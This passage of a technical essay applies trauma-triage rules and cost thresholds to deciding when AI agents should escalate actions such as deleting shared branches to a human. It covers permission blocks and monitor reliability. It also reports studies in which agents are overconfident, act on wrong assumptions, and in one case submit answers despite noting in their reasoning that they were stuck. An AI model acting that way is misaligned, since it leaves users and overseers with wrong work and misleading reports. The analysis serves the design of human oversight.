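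If any one of the five triggers were always enough to force escalation, some agents could do almost nothing on their own. An email agent would have to escalate every message, because each one is irreversible and reaches another person. An operator can narrow a trigger by requiring two conditions together, such as an irreversible action on something the agent didn't create, or by writing exceptions. Anthropic's defaults allow an agent to install software packages that the project already lists and to push code to the branch it is working on. Exceptions must also be narrow. When a user turns on auto mode, Claude Code drops any existing permission to run all Python scripts, because a script can contain almost any command.

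Escalation rules could also have two tiers, as the trauma guideline does. Red triggers would go straight to a person, and yellow ones would go first to a cheaper check, such as review by a second model.

### Applying the triggers to "clean up old branches"

Before deleting anything, the agent that received this request could tell that three of the five triggers applied: irreversibility, shared systems and missing authority. It knew that the branches were shared, and it couldn't count on a colleague having a copy. The user's message named no branch, didn't mention the server and didn't use the word "delete". The other two triggers didn't apply, because no data would leave the company and no money would change hands.

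None of the three requires the agent to doubt its reading of the request. That is their main value here, because an agent that has misunderstood its user may still be quite confident.

The agent can still do useful work before it asks, such as listing each branch with its author, the date of its last change, and whether the main version of the code already contains its work. It can then ask whether the user wants to remove the branches from the shared server or only from their own machine. This asks directly about what the request left open, whereas "May I run this command?" leaves the user to spot the problem.

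Suppose the user had instead named two branches and asked the agent to delete them from the server. The authority trigger would no longer apply, but the other two would. Documentation on Arantic's site, which mirrors Anthropic's, distinguishes a soft block, which is lifted if the user's message describes the exact action, from a hard block, which remains even if the user explicitly asks. Escalation triggers can be divided the same way. A soft trigger would suit the branch deletion, since asking the user again would add little, while a hard trigger might suit a large payment that needs a second person's consent.

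### Fixed rules or scores

A score is the main alternative to a list of triggers. Cowley and colleagues give the example of a formula that gives different weights to a patient's sex, smoking, history of sickness and use of opioids, and turns the total into a probability of nausea after surgery. A score can respond to several weak signs that would each be harmless alone. For example, an agent that is changing many files on a vague instruction, in a project it hasn't seen before, might deserve a human's attention even though no single trigger applies.

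Fixed rules are easier to audit. Anyone with the log can check whether a condition held and whether the agent escalated, just as the Swiss hospital could identify 72 missed patients who had met a criterion. Rules also don't depend on the agent's confidence, and some override the user's own settings. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, still applies deny rules when a user has turned off all permission prompts. Stiell and colleagues suggest that busy doctors may find a yes-or-no rule easier to use than a probability, but this matters less for software, which can apply a formula as easily as a list.

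Rules cover only the cases their writers thought of. *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury* (Holmberg, Mani and colleagues, 2022) examined the 29 Swedish criteria in 626 patients. Of the 47 severely injured patients who did not qualify for a full alert, 23 met none of the criteria. Most of those 23 had fallen less than five metres or been hit by a blunt object. The researchers looked for a further criterion that would have caught the missed patients and found none worth adding.

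Adding rules also has diminishing returns, as the Swedish figures show.

| Criteria in use | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 based on vital signs | 44.8% | 6.7% |
| 16 that call the full team | 62.6% | 17.7% |
| All 29 | 84.7% | 60.9% |

The last 13 criteria raised sensitivity by 22 points and the false-alarm rate by 43. The exact rates apply only to patients in the trauma registry, but an operator who adds a trigger after every incident should expect a similar pattern.

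The trauma guideline's fixed criteria set a minimum, and the crew may use their judgement to send other patients to a trauma centre. An agent could likewise escalate additional cases because of a score or its own uncertainty, but neither would override a mandatory trigger.

### Adding a rule and retiring it

An operator can test a new trigger in roughly the order that doctors test a decision rule. First, the operator runs it on old logs and counts how often it would have fired, how many of those cases needed a human, and how many no other trigger would have caught. Second, the operator runs it silently on new work, including work by teams whose logs did not shape it. *A matched-pair cluster design study protocol*, which plans a trial of a rule for neck injuries, warns that many rules do badly in a new population, either because they fitted the original data too closely or because the condition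 is more or less common there. The trigger should start interrupting people only after both tests, ideally in some teams before others, so that the operator has a comparison like the control hospital in the 1994 ankle trial.

Rules against rare disasters should be written without waiting for this process. The trauma panel added suspicion of child abuse to its guideline because such cases are hard to spot and can be devastating. An operator can likewise forbid agents to delete a production database without human approval, even if no agent has tried to. Such a rule should have a named owner and a review date.

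A short run of needless alerts is not enough evidence to retire a rule. One Swedish criterion, for unbelted occupants in crashes above 50 km/h, fired 25 times without a severe injury. Holmberg and colleagues call it a possible candidate for removal but want more data. They are right to be cautious, because after *n* alerts without a true case, the actual share of justified alerts could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 12% here. Showing that fewer than one alert in 1,000 is justified would take about 3,000 alerts without a true case.

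The choice of reference standard can also make a good rule look bad. The Swedish criterion for penetrating wounds fired 47 times and identified only 12 severe injuries. Yet of the 32 patients whose full alerts on this criterion counted as over-triage, 14 needed an emergency procedure. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in Korea, where penetrating torso wounds did not predict a high injury score but did predict surgery within 24 hours. Similarly, an agent's trigger on uploads may rarely stop a leak but often lead users to choose a safer destination. The operator should count those cases before removing the trigger. A trigger that works may also prevent the incidents that would show it is needed.

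After retiring a trigger, the operator should keep recording the cases it would have escalated. An earlier trauma panel dropped the criterion for patients who took more than 20 minutes to free from a vehicle, partly because it expected the vehicle damage criterion to cover them. Later research showed that needing to be freed at all predicted serious injury, and the 2021 panel restored the criterion without a time limit.

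Old rules can also stay in use after a guideline drops them. Newgard and colleagues cite a study of six American regions in which 36% of the criteria in use had been dropped from the national guideline or were never in it. Software makes it easier to update every copy at once, but also easier to lose rules by accident. According to the documentation on Arantic's site, a user who writes a custom list of soft blocks without the marker for the defaults discards every built-in soft block, including the one on production releases.

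## Setting the threshold from the costs of error and review

Cases that meet a mandatory trigger always go to a human. For the rest, the operator has to set an escalation threshold by weighing the cost of human review against the cost of error.

### The basic rule

Suppose an agent proposes an action that has a probability *p* of being right. If the agent escalates, a person spends time on the question, at a cost of *c*. If it acts and is wrong, the error costs *C*. If it acts and is right, there is no cost. The expected cost of acting is therefore (1 − *p*)*C*, and escalating is cheaper when

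*c* < (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *c*/*C*.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that 1 − *c*/*C* is the only threshold that minimises expected cost, provided that the agent's confidence is calibrated.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so an operator can state both in minutes of work. If a question takes one minute and a bad edit in a sandbox takes four minutes to undo, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% confident. If a colleague loses eight hours of work when the agent wrongly deletes a branch, the threshold is 99.8%. An agent that does both kinds of work needs a separate threshold for each.

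Each question to a human takes a minute to read, interrupts the reviewer and leaves the agent idle while it waits. When reviewers are busy, each question also delays the others. *Queue & AI* (2026) counts this delay as part of the burden of each review, so a busier team should review only the decisions that are more likely to be wrong.

The rule also shows how much poor calibration raises the expected cost. With *C* = 20*c*, the right threshold is 95%. An agent that overestimates its accuracy by ten points will act on decisions that are only 85% likely to be right, where the expected cost of acting is 3*c*, three times the cost of asking. An agent that underestimates its accuracy by four points will ask about decisions that are 98% likely to be right, where asking costs *c* and acting has an expected cost of only 0.4*c*. Telling a model the two costs doesn't guarantee that it will apply the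 formula, so some operators may prefer to have software apply it.

### Chow's rule and the treatment threshold

The rule long predates AI agents. Chow derived it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) for pattern recognition systems, which should decline to classify an input when the expected loss from their best guess exceeds the loss from declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that following this rule requires little information. If the loss from declining is a fifth of the loss from an error, the system only needs to determine whether its best guess is more than 80% likely to be right. It doesn't need to distinguish 88% from 96%. Similarly, an agent's confidence needs to be accurate mainly near the threshold.

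In medicine the rule comes from Pauker and Kassirer, who asked how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give their answer as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. The formula applies to agents if "the action is wrong" replaces the disease and "ask a human" replaces the treatment. Asking about a wrong action saves *C* − *c*, and asking about a right one wastes *c*, so the threshold is an error probability of *c*/*C*, the same as in Chow's rule. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* extends the threshold to referring a patient to a higher level of care, which is even closer to an agent escalating a decision.

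Doctors can also order a test before deciding whether to treat, so Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the test is worth doing because its result could change the decision.

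An agent's test might be a dry run, or a check on whether the main version of the code already contains a branch's work. Suppose *C* = 20*c*, the test costs a tenth as much as asking a person, and it flags 80% of wrong actions and 10% of right ones. The agent asks a person about anything the test flags and otherwise acts. The lowest-cost policy is then as follows.

| Chance that the action is wrong | Cheapest option |
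|---|---|
| Below 1.3% | Act |
| 1.3% to 17% | Run the check first |
| Above 17% | Ask a person immediately |

Without the check, the agent would switch from acting to asking at 5%, where both cost *c*. Checking first costs only about 0.44*c* at that point. The middle zone widens as the test gets better. According to *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, its two ends depend on the test's likelihood ratios, which the American trauma panel also used to choose its criteria.

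### When the reviewer misses errors

The basic rule assumes that the reviewer always gets it right. As *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) explains, Chow's rule is the special case of a more general problem in which the second decision-maker is perfect. Suppose instead that the reviewer catches only a share *d* of errors. Escalating then costs *c* plus the expected cost of the errors that get through:

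*c* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*C*.

This is less than the cost of acting, (1 − *p*)*C*, when the error probability 1 − *p* exceeds *c*/(*dC*). The confidence threshold becomes 1 − *c*/(*dC*).

With *C* = 20*c*, the threshold is 95% for a perfect reviewer and 90% for one who catches half of all errors. If the reviewer catches 13.6%, a rate measured in people judging agents' requests, the threshold drops to about 63%. Below a catch rate of 5%, asking isn't worth its cost even when the action is certain to be wrong.

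Doctors make the same correction for weak treatments. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth giving only to people whose risk is above 10%. If it cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. The reviewer's catch rate affects the threshold for review in the same way as the drug's effectiveness affects the threshold for treatment.

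A catch rate describes a reviewer who either stops a proposal or lets it through, but other reviewers redo the work. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) models a person who checks a field that software has read from a document. After the check, the field has a fixed chance *r* of being wrong, regardless of the software's confidence. Review is worthwhile when that confidence is below 1 − *r* − *c*/*C*. With *r* at 2% and *C* = 20*c*, the threshold is 93%. The two formulas differ most for very doubtful cases, where a reviewer who redoes the work removes almost all of the risk, while one who stops or passes the proposal removes only a fixed share.

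Reviewers can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study of environmental AI, calculated that sending a chosen set of cases to a reviewer would improve overall accuracy only if the reviewer was right more than 93.05% of the time. A reviewer who was right 90% of the time would have lowered accuracy. In the experiment, the break-even point fell between 90% and 95%, as predicted.

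The catch rate also depends on the question. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), asking carries no penalty, and the best policy is to defer whenever the human is at least as likely as the model to be right. The human may be the better judge because they know something the model doesn't. A user knows which branches they meant, so a question about their intentions should have a high catch rate, but the same user may not know whether a long command is safe. An operator who uses a single average catch rate for both will ask too few questions about intentions and too many about safety.

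### A third option

Acting at 70% confidence may still be unsafe when the threshold is 63%. The threshold fell because asking had become nearly useless, while the expected cost of acting stayed the same. The agent therefore needs a third option, such as stopping without finishing the task. Stopping also has a cost, since somebody still has to do the work and a delay can do harm, for example if the agent was fixing a security hole. The table assumes that *C* = 20*c* and stopping costs 3*c*.

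| Chance that the action is wrong | Act | Ask, perfect reviewer | Ask, 13.6% catch rate | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4*c* | 1*c* | 1.3*c* | 3*c* |
| 10% | 2*c* | 1*c* | 2.7*c* | 3*c* |
| 30% | 6*c* | 1*c* | 6.2*c* | 3*c* |
| 60% | 12*c* | 1*c* | 11.4*c* | 3*c* |

With a perfect reviewer, the agent never has a reason to stop. With the weak reviewer, asking never has the lowest cost, so the agent should act when its chance of error is below 15% and otherwise stop. The threshold for acting alone is therefore an 85% chance of being right, rather than 63%. Asking the weak reviewer becomes worthwhile only if stopping costs more than about 7*c*, and then only in some cases.

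The agent may also be able to make the task reversible, for example by archiving the old branches instead of deleting them. Suppose archiving costs an extra 0.5*c* and reduces the cost of an error from 20*c* to 2*c*. Archiving then has a lower expected cost than deleting if the chance of error is above about 3%, and a lower expected cost than asking even a perfect reviewer if that chance is below 25%. For many routine tasks, making errors easier to undo will save more than setting the threshold precisely.

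### Minimising cost or capping misses

Trauma systems usually start with a limit on misses rather than with costs. An operator can do the same by choosing the threshold at which the agent escalates, say, 95% of the cases that need a human, and then counting the false alarms.

One reason to work this way is that the cost of an error and the cost of declining to decide may come in different units, such as injuries and working hours (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* compares three goals: minimising total cost, deciding as many cases as possible while keeping the average loss on them below a limit, and minimising that loss while deciding at least a fixed share of cases. All three lead to the same kind of policy, which decides cases with an expected loss below some level and declines those above it, but they set that level differently.

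The two approaches still respond differently when the work changes. Under the cost rule, the threshold stays the same as long as the costs do, even if the miss rate changes. A cap on misses means the threshold has to move whenever dangerous actions become harder to recognise. The cap therefore makes protection more predictable but the number of questions less predictable.

*Determining the Optimal Cutoff Value for the Reverse Shock Index* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the method of choosing a cutoff can matter. The study analysed 333,995 young trauma patients in Korea, 240 of whom died in hospital. It scored each child from blood pressure, heart rate and level of consciousness, and set cutoffs for three age groups using two methods. The first maximised the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The second came as close as possible to the American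 College of Surgeons' limits of 5% for under-triage and 35% for over-triage.

| How the cutoffs were chosen | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Youden index | 15.42% | 2.27% |
| Closest to the College's limits | 9.17% | 30.94% |

The second set of cutoffs flagged 15 more of the children who died and about 95,700 more of those who survived, or roughly 6,400 extra false alarms for each extra death identified. Choi and colleagues recommend it because triage aims above all to avoid misses. The Youden index also implies a judgement about how bad each kind of error is, although it looks neutral. It gives the two error rates equal weight, and with about 1,390 survivors for each death, this treats one miss as equal to about 1,390 false alarms.

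Neither approach helps much if the agent's risk scores are poor. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model score the risk of 125 actions by coding agents. Turan treated allowing a catastrophic action as 50 times as bad as asking a needless question, and under that weighting the best policy was to escalate almost everything. Avoiding all misses also meant escalating nearly every safe action. The test was deliberately hard, and 83 of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking, so an agent doing ordinary work would probably need to escalate much less. Turan acknowledges that the ratio of 50 is a choice and that a smaller one would have given a different threshold.

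### The price implied by a tolerance

An operator who sets a maximum miss rate implicitly sets the cost of an error relative to the cost of an escalation. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) recounts Chow's finding that the slope of the curve relating errors to rejections equals the rejection threshold. If reviewers are reliable and escalating 100 more cases would stop 5 more errors, deciding not to escalate them makes sense only if an error costs less than 20 times as much as an escalation.

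The same calculation works for triage. *An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries* (Pollard, Fuller and colleagues, 2022) modelled nine tools that English ambulance crews might use to choose between a major trauma centre and a local hospital. About 9% of the simulated patients were severely injured. For five of the tools, the table shows how many extra patients without severe injuries would go to a trauma centre for each extra severely injured patient sent there, compared with the tool in the row above. These ratios follow from the published accuracy figures and ignore later transfers between hospitals.

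| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Extra needless journeys per extra severe injury caught |
|---|---|---|
| 28.4% | 11.4% | – |
| 57.0% | 20.0% | 3 |
| 87.5% | 37.2% | 6 |
| 90.4% | 41.6% | 15 |
| 99.8% | 97.5% | 61 |

The English health service normally pays between £20,000 and £30,000 for an extra year of life in full health. At £30,000, the best tool was the one with 87.5% sensitivity. Choosing it means accepting about 6 needless journeys to catch one more severe injury, but not 15. At £20,000, the best tool was the first, which initially misses more than two thirds of severe injuries. A 5% limit on misses would favour tools closer to the last row, where catching each extra severe injury takes 61 needless journeys.

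These results don't show that the College's limit is wrong. If moderately injured patients also benefit from trauma centres, even a quarter as much as severely injured ones do, the most sensitive tool becomes the best choice at £30,000. The model also assumes that about a third of the missed patients are later transferred to a trauma centre, which reduces the harm from a miss.

Few people who set triage thresholds state the trade-off they want. *'Endless variation on a theme'*, a review of trauma triage tools from the UK and other countries, found no tool with an explicitly defined target balance between sensitivity and specificity. Several British ambulance services changed the thresholds in their tools during the COVID-19 pandemic to keep emergency departments from being overwhelmed, and kept the new thresholds afterwards.

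An operator can avoid this by recording, next to the threshold, how many reviews it implies are worth doing to prevent one error. The operator can also start by asking people for that number and set the threshold from it. Vickers and colleagues imagine a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer, which gives a threshold of 10%. For an agent, the operator could ask a team how many questions it would answer to prevent one wrongly deleted branch. If the answer is 200, the agent should ask whenever the chance of error is above 0.5%.

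### Checking a threshold against two simple policies

A threshold is worth having only if it does better than escalating everything or escalating nothing. Decision curve analysis, which medical researchers use to judge diagnostic tests, makes this comparison with a measure called net benefit:

net benefit = (correct escalations − needless escalations × *t*/(1 − *t*)) ÷ all cases,

where *t* is the error probability at which escalation becomes worthwhile. The fraction *t*/(1 − *t*) converts needless escalations into the same units as correct ones. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer was at least 20%. The fraction is then one quarter, so he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as a needless biopsy. At 5%, a miss is 19 times as bad. This matches *C* = 20*c* in the basic rule, because catching an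 error saves *C* but still costs *c*.

The table applies the formula to the former Swedish criteria in the TRAUMALERT study and gives the net benefit per 100 patients. Those criteria produced 43 justified and 107 needless full alerts.

| *t* | A miss is as bad as | Former criteria | Full team for everyone | Full team for no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 needless alerts | 3.4 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 needless alerts | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0 |
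| 10% | 9 needless alerts | 2.6 | −2.4 | 0 |
| 30% | 2.3 needless alerts | −0.2 | −31.7 | 0 |

The criteria beat both simple policies when *t* is between 4.8% and 28.7%. In the two-by-two table, the lower limit is the share of unescalated patients who were severely injured (misses). The upper limit is the share of full alerts that were justified. If a miss is more than about 20 times as bad as a needless alert, calling the full team for everyone would be better than using the criteria.

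An operator can make the same check from an audit. If one in 1,000 unescalated actions is a miss, the threshold is better than escalating everything unless a miss is at least 999 times as bad as a needless question. This calculation assumes that reviewers would judge every case equally well, which makes escalating everything look better than it is.

People who disagree about the cost ratio can compare policies across a range of ratios. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* does this for a model that decides which samples to escalate to an expert. It focuses on thresholds from 5% to 30%. A 5% threshold treats a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as a needless escalation, and a 30% threshold treats it as about 2.3 times as bad. If one policy is best across the whole range, people can adopt it without agreeing on the exact ratio.

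Net benefit also reveals when a model's predicted probabilities are wrong, which some accuracy measures miss. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a model's predicted risks by ten. The model would still rank patients just as well, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would be told it was 4% and would decline a biopsy. An agent's confidence scores can be wrong in the same way, and the errors may differ between kinds of action. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's single threshold is not optimal when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. Operators could likewise set separate thresholds for deletions, payments and messages.

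### Harms that are too large or too hard to price

The formula becomes less useful as errors become more serious. If an error is a million times as bad as asking a question, the agent should act alone only when it is more than 99.9999% sure. Showing that the error rate is below one in a million would take about three million similar actions without an error, which is impractical, so a mandatory trigger is better here.

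Even a mandatory trigger offers limited protection if the reviewer is unreliable. A reviewer who catches half of all errors will let through half of the catastrophic ones. When an error could be catastrophic, an operator may do better to remove the agent's access, require two people to approve the action, or make sure a backup exists first.

Minimising expected cost also treats a 1% chance of losing £1 million as equal to a certain loss of £10,000. A company that the larger loss would bankrupt has good reason to treat them differently. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that doctors' actual thresholds often differ from the calculated ones, partly because people don't always maximise expected value. They also note that some later models take regret into account. These departures from the formula aren't necessarily mistakes. An operator who wants extra caution should openly set a stricter limit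 rather than inflate the estimate of *C*, which would mislead anyone who later used it for another purpose.

Some harms, such as a breach of confidence, have no obvious price. A cap on misses is reasonable for these harms, as long as someone also works out how many questions the cap will require.

### Who pays

So far *c* and *C* have been costs to everyone together, but different people often bear them. When a user's agent deletes a colleague's branch without asking, the colleague loses a day so that the user can save a minute. Suppose *C* = 20*c* and the user bears only a tenth of the cost of an error. The threshold that suits the user is then 50%, although the right one for the team is 95%. Conversely, a compliance department that gets blamed for errors but doesn't pay for reviewers' time will want too many escalations.

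Payments within an organisation can have the same effect. In the English study, the best triage tool depended on the extra fees that trauma centres receive for each qualifying patient. With the existing fees, and a year of healthy life valued at £20,000, the best tool caught 28.4% of severe injuries. Without the fees, the best tool for the same patients caught 87.5%.

Doctors partly avoid this problem when the same patient bears both the harm of a treatment and the harm of going without it. Djulbegovic and colleagues can then use the patient's own values in the formula to weight the harms of treatment relative to those of the disease. An agent's user can reasonably choose the weight when only their own files are at risk. If an error would harm others, the operator should count the harm to everyone affected and not let the user lower the threshold alone.

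## Whether agents know when to ask

The threshold formula needs an estimate of how likely each action is to be right. An agent that estimates this badly, or ignores the costs, will escalate the wrong cases even if the operator has chosen the threshold well. *Act or Escalate?*, by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, tests language models for both faults.

### The thresholds models start with

The study tested eight models on five sets of decisions that people had already made. In four of them, the models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve an application, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. The fifth, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, served only as a side check.

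Each test had two turns. First the model read the case and made a prediction, usually with an accuracy signal, which was a sentence based on a simple statistical model, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. Then the model saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. Because the signal supplied an accuracy figure, the researchers could study how a model used such a figure separately from how well it could produce one.

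Every model escalated less as accuracy rose, but some escalated far more than others at the same accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a line to each model's results to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. The last column of the table shows this implicit threshold as a cost ratio, calculated with the basic rule.

| Model | Implicit threshold | An error is as bad as |
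|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 questions |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 questions |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 questions |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 questions |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 questions |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12 questions |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | – |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its decisions even if it got them all right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicts its threshold. An operator who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and changed nothing else would get an agent much readier to act alone.

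The researchers then removed the signal to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalated 30% of cases without the signal, they took its self-estimate to be the accuracy at which it had escalated 30% with the signal. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with a self-estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its self-estimate was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

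This method assumes that a model applies the same threshold with and without a signal. If it doesn't, some of the self-estimates could be very inaccurate. The differences between tasks are still a good reason to check an agent's calibration separately for each kind of action.

### Learned arithmetic

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tried to make two of the models follow a cost ratio of 4:1, for which the right threshold is 75%. They counted a decision as correct if the model escalated when accuracy for that type of case was below 75% and acted when it was above.

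| What the model had | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Signal and the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Signal and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Signal, cost ratio and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen improved only when it was both given the cost ratio and allowed to reason about it. GPT-5-mini improved with either one alone and improved most with both, but it still got about one decision in eight wrong.

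Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that copy the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result is above 1. The model then scored 100% in eleven of twelve combinations of dataset and wording, and 98.3% in the other. It scored 100% on the film ratings, although the training had left them out.

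Without the signal, the model's score fell to about 84%. It still went through the same steps, but it made up an accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%. Such a guess does little harm at extreme cost ratios. At 2:1 the threshold is 50%, so any guess in that range leads the model to act, which is usually right. At 50:1 the threshold is 98%, so any such guess leads it to escalate, which is also usually right. At 4:1 the right choice depends much more on the case, and the model was correct only 48% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

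The model had therefore learned to apply a formula to a number in its prompt. The training never required it to work out that number from its own uncertainty, and it couldn't do so when the number was missing. A few lines of code can do the same arithmetic, so an operator gains little from this kind of fine-tuning and still needs a trustworthy estimate to put into the formula.

### Five ways to estimate the chance of error

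The simplest way to gauge an agent's uncertainty is to ask how confident it is. This needs no past data and almost no extra computing, but the answer may contain very little information. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,665 confidence ratings from chatbots judging how urgently a person needed care. The chatbots rated their confidence as high 95.6% of the time, including for all 23 emergencies they missed. An operator can correct ratings that are always ten points too high, but no correction can separate good answers from bad ones if they all get the same rating.

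Some newer models do better. In *ELICITED* (2026), a triage test in which models gather information through conversation, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they severely under-triaged a patient. Other models reported higher confidence in such cases.

An operator can also have the agent generate several complete answers to the same question, and have the software escalate the decision if they differ in meaning. The agent has to compare proposed actions before it carries out any of them. The method fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. The psychiatric chatbots gave nearly identical answers when Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated a question, but they chose the right level of urgency only 53% of the time.

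Asking a question in a different format can reveal uncertainty that repeating it does not. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave models the same asthma case 25 times in each of two formats. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose emergency care when it had to answer with a letter, but recommended it every time when it could answer in its own words. Repeated samples in only one format would have shown no disagreement.

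A separate predictor is a model that learns from the agent's past work to estimate how likely its next answer is to be right. It might use features of the task, the text of the answer or the agent's internal activity, which customers of closed models usually can't see. Unlike an automated reviewer, it doesn't judge whether an action is allowed. It needs many past cases with known outcomes, and it goes out of date when the agent or its work changes. Its estimates are also averages for similar cases. If an agent is right about 91% of loans of a certain type, that figure can't show whether a particular loan is among the 9% the agent gets wrong.

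Conformal prediction is a statistical method that, in its usual form, uses past cases to produce, for each new case, a set of possible answers guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. An agent could act when the set contains a single answer and ask when it contains several.

A version better suited to escalation limits the miss rate directly. The operator collects past cases that needed a human, records their risk scores, and escalates any new case that scores at least as high as the lowest of them. If there are 19 past cases, the next case that needs a human is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 20, so the chance that it scores below the other 19 and gets missed is at most 1 in 20, or 5%. A 1% limit requires 99 past cases.

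The scores don't need to be calibrated for this to work, but the guarantee has three weaknesses:

- It holds only if future cases resemble the past ones, so a new model or a new kind of task can invalidate it.
- It is an average. If a quarter of the cases that need a human are payments, the agent could miss 20% of those and still have an overall miss rate of 5%. An unlucky set of 19 past cases can also give a worse threshold than the average suggests.
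- It doesn't limit false alarms. If the risk scores are poor, keeping misses down to 5% may mean escalating nearly everything, much as in Turan's test of risk scores for coding agents.

The last approach updates the estimate while the agent works. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, calls this self-escalation. A cheaper model starts the task, and software watches for signs of trouble, such as uncertainty about the next word. After each sign it recalculates the probability that the finished answer will be right. It hands the task to a stronger model when that probability falls below

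*q* − *c*/*C* + *s*/*C*,

where *q* is the stronger model's chance of being right, *c* the cost of handing over, *C* the cost of an error, and *s* what it would cost the cheaper model to finish. If the stronger model is always right and the work is nearly done, this becomes the basic rule, 1 − *c*/*C*.

Suppose a task starts with a 90% chance of success, or odds of 9 to 1. A sign twice as common in failing runs as in successful ones halves the odds to 4.5 to 1, or an 82% chance. A second such sign halves the odds again, lowering the chance to 69%. If the stronger model is right 90% of the time and handing the task to it is a tenth as bad as an error, the threshold near the end of the work is 80%, so the software hands over after the second sign. This rule leaves out the benefit of waiting for more evidence. Shaikh also derives a policy that includes this benefit, and proves that the policy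 is still a threshold that changes over time.

The method needs labelled runs to learn what each sign means. It treats the signs as independent, so two signs with the same cause would count twice. It also fails when the cheaper model is wrong but shows no sign of uncertainty. Shaikh proves that the extra cost depends on how well calibrated the probability is, and concludes that operators gain more from better calibration than from a more sophisticated decision rule. In a first test, a small coding model handed over to a larger one. Handing over during the run did better at equal cost than waiting for the small model to finish before deciding, but the test used a constant threshold instead of the full policy. To hand over to a person instead, an operator would have to estimate *q* and *c* for that person.

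### Tests of asking for help

Agents often discover what they don't know only after they have started. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, from Scale AI, tests this with 300 software and database tasks. In each task, annotators removed three to five pieces of information, obscured them, or made them contradictory. The agent could question a language model that played the human and answered only questions about these gaps. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the databases, but just 11% when it could only read the tasks.

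The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model and type of task | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
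| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

All the models asked about too few gaps, and many of the questions they did ask were irrelevant. The GPT models usually went ahead on a wrong assumption without noticing that anything was missing. Claude sometimes did notice, and in 45% of one class of its failures, it recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. An outside check of the reasoning might catch such cases, but it would not help with an agent that never noticed the gap.

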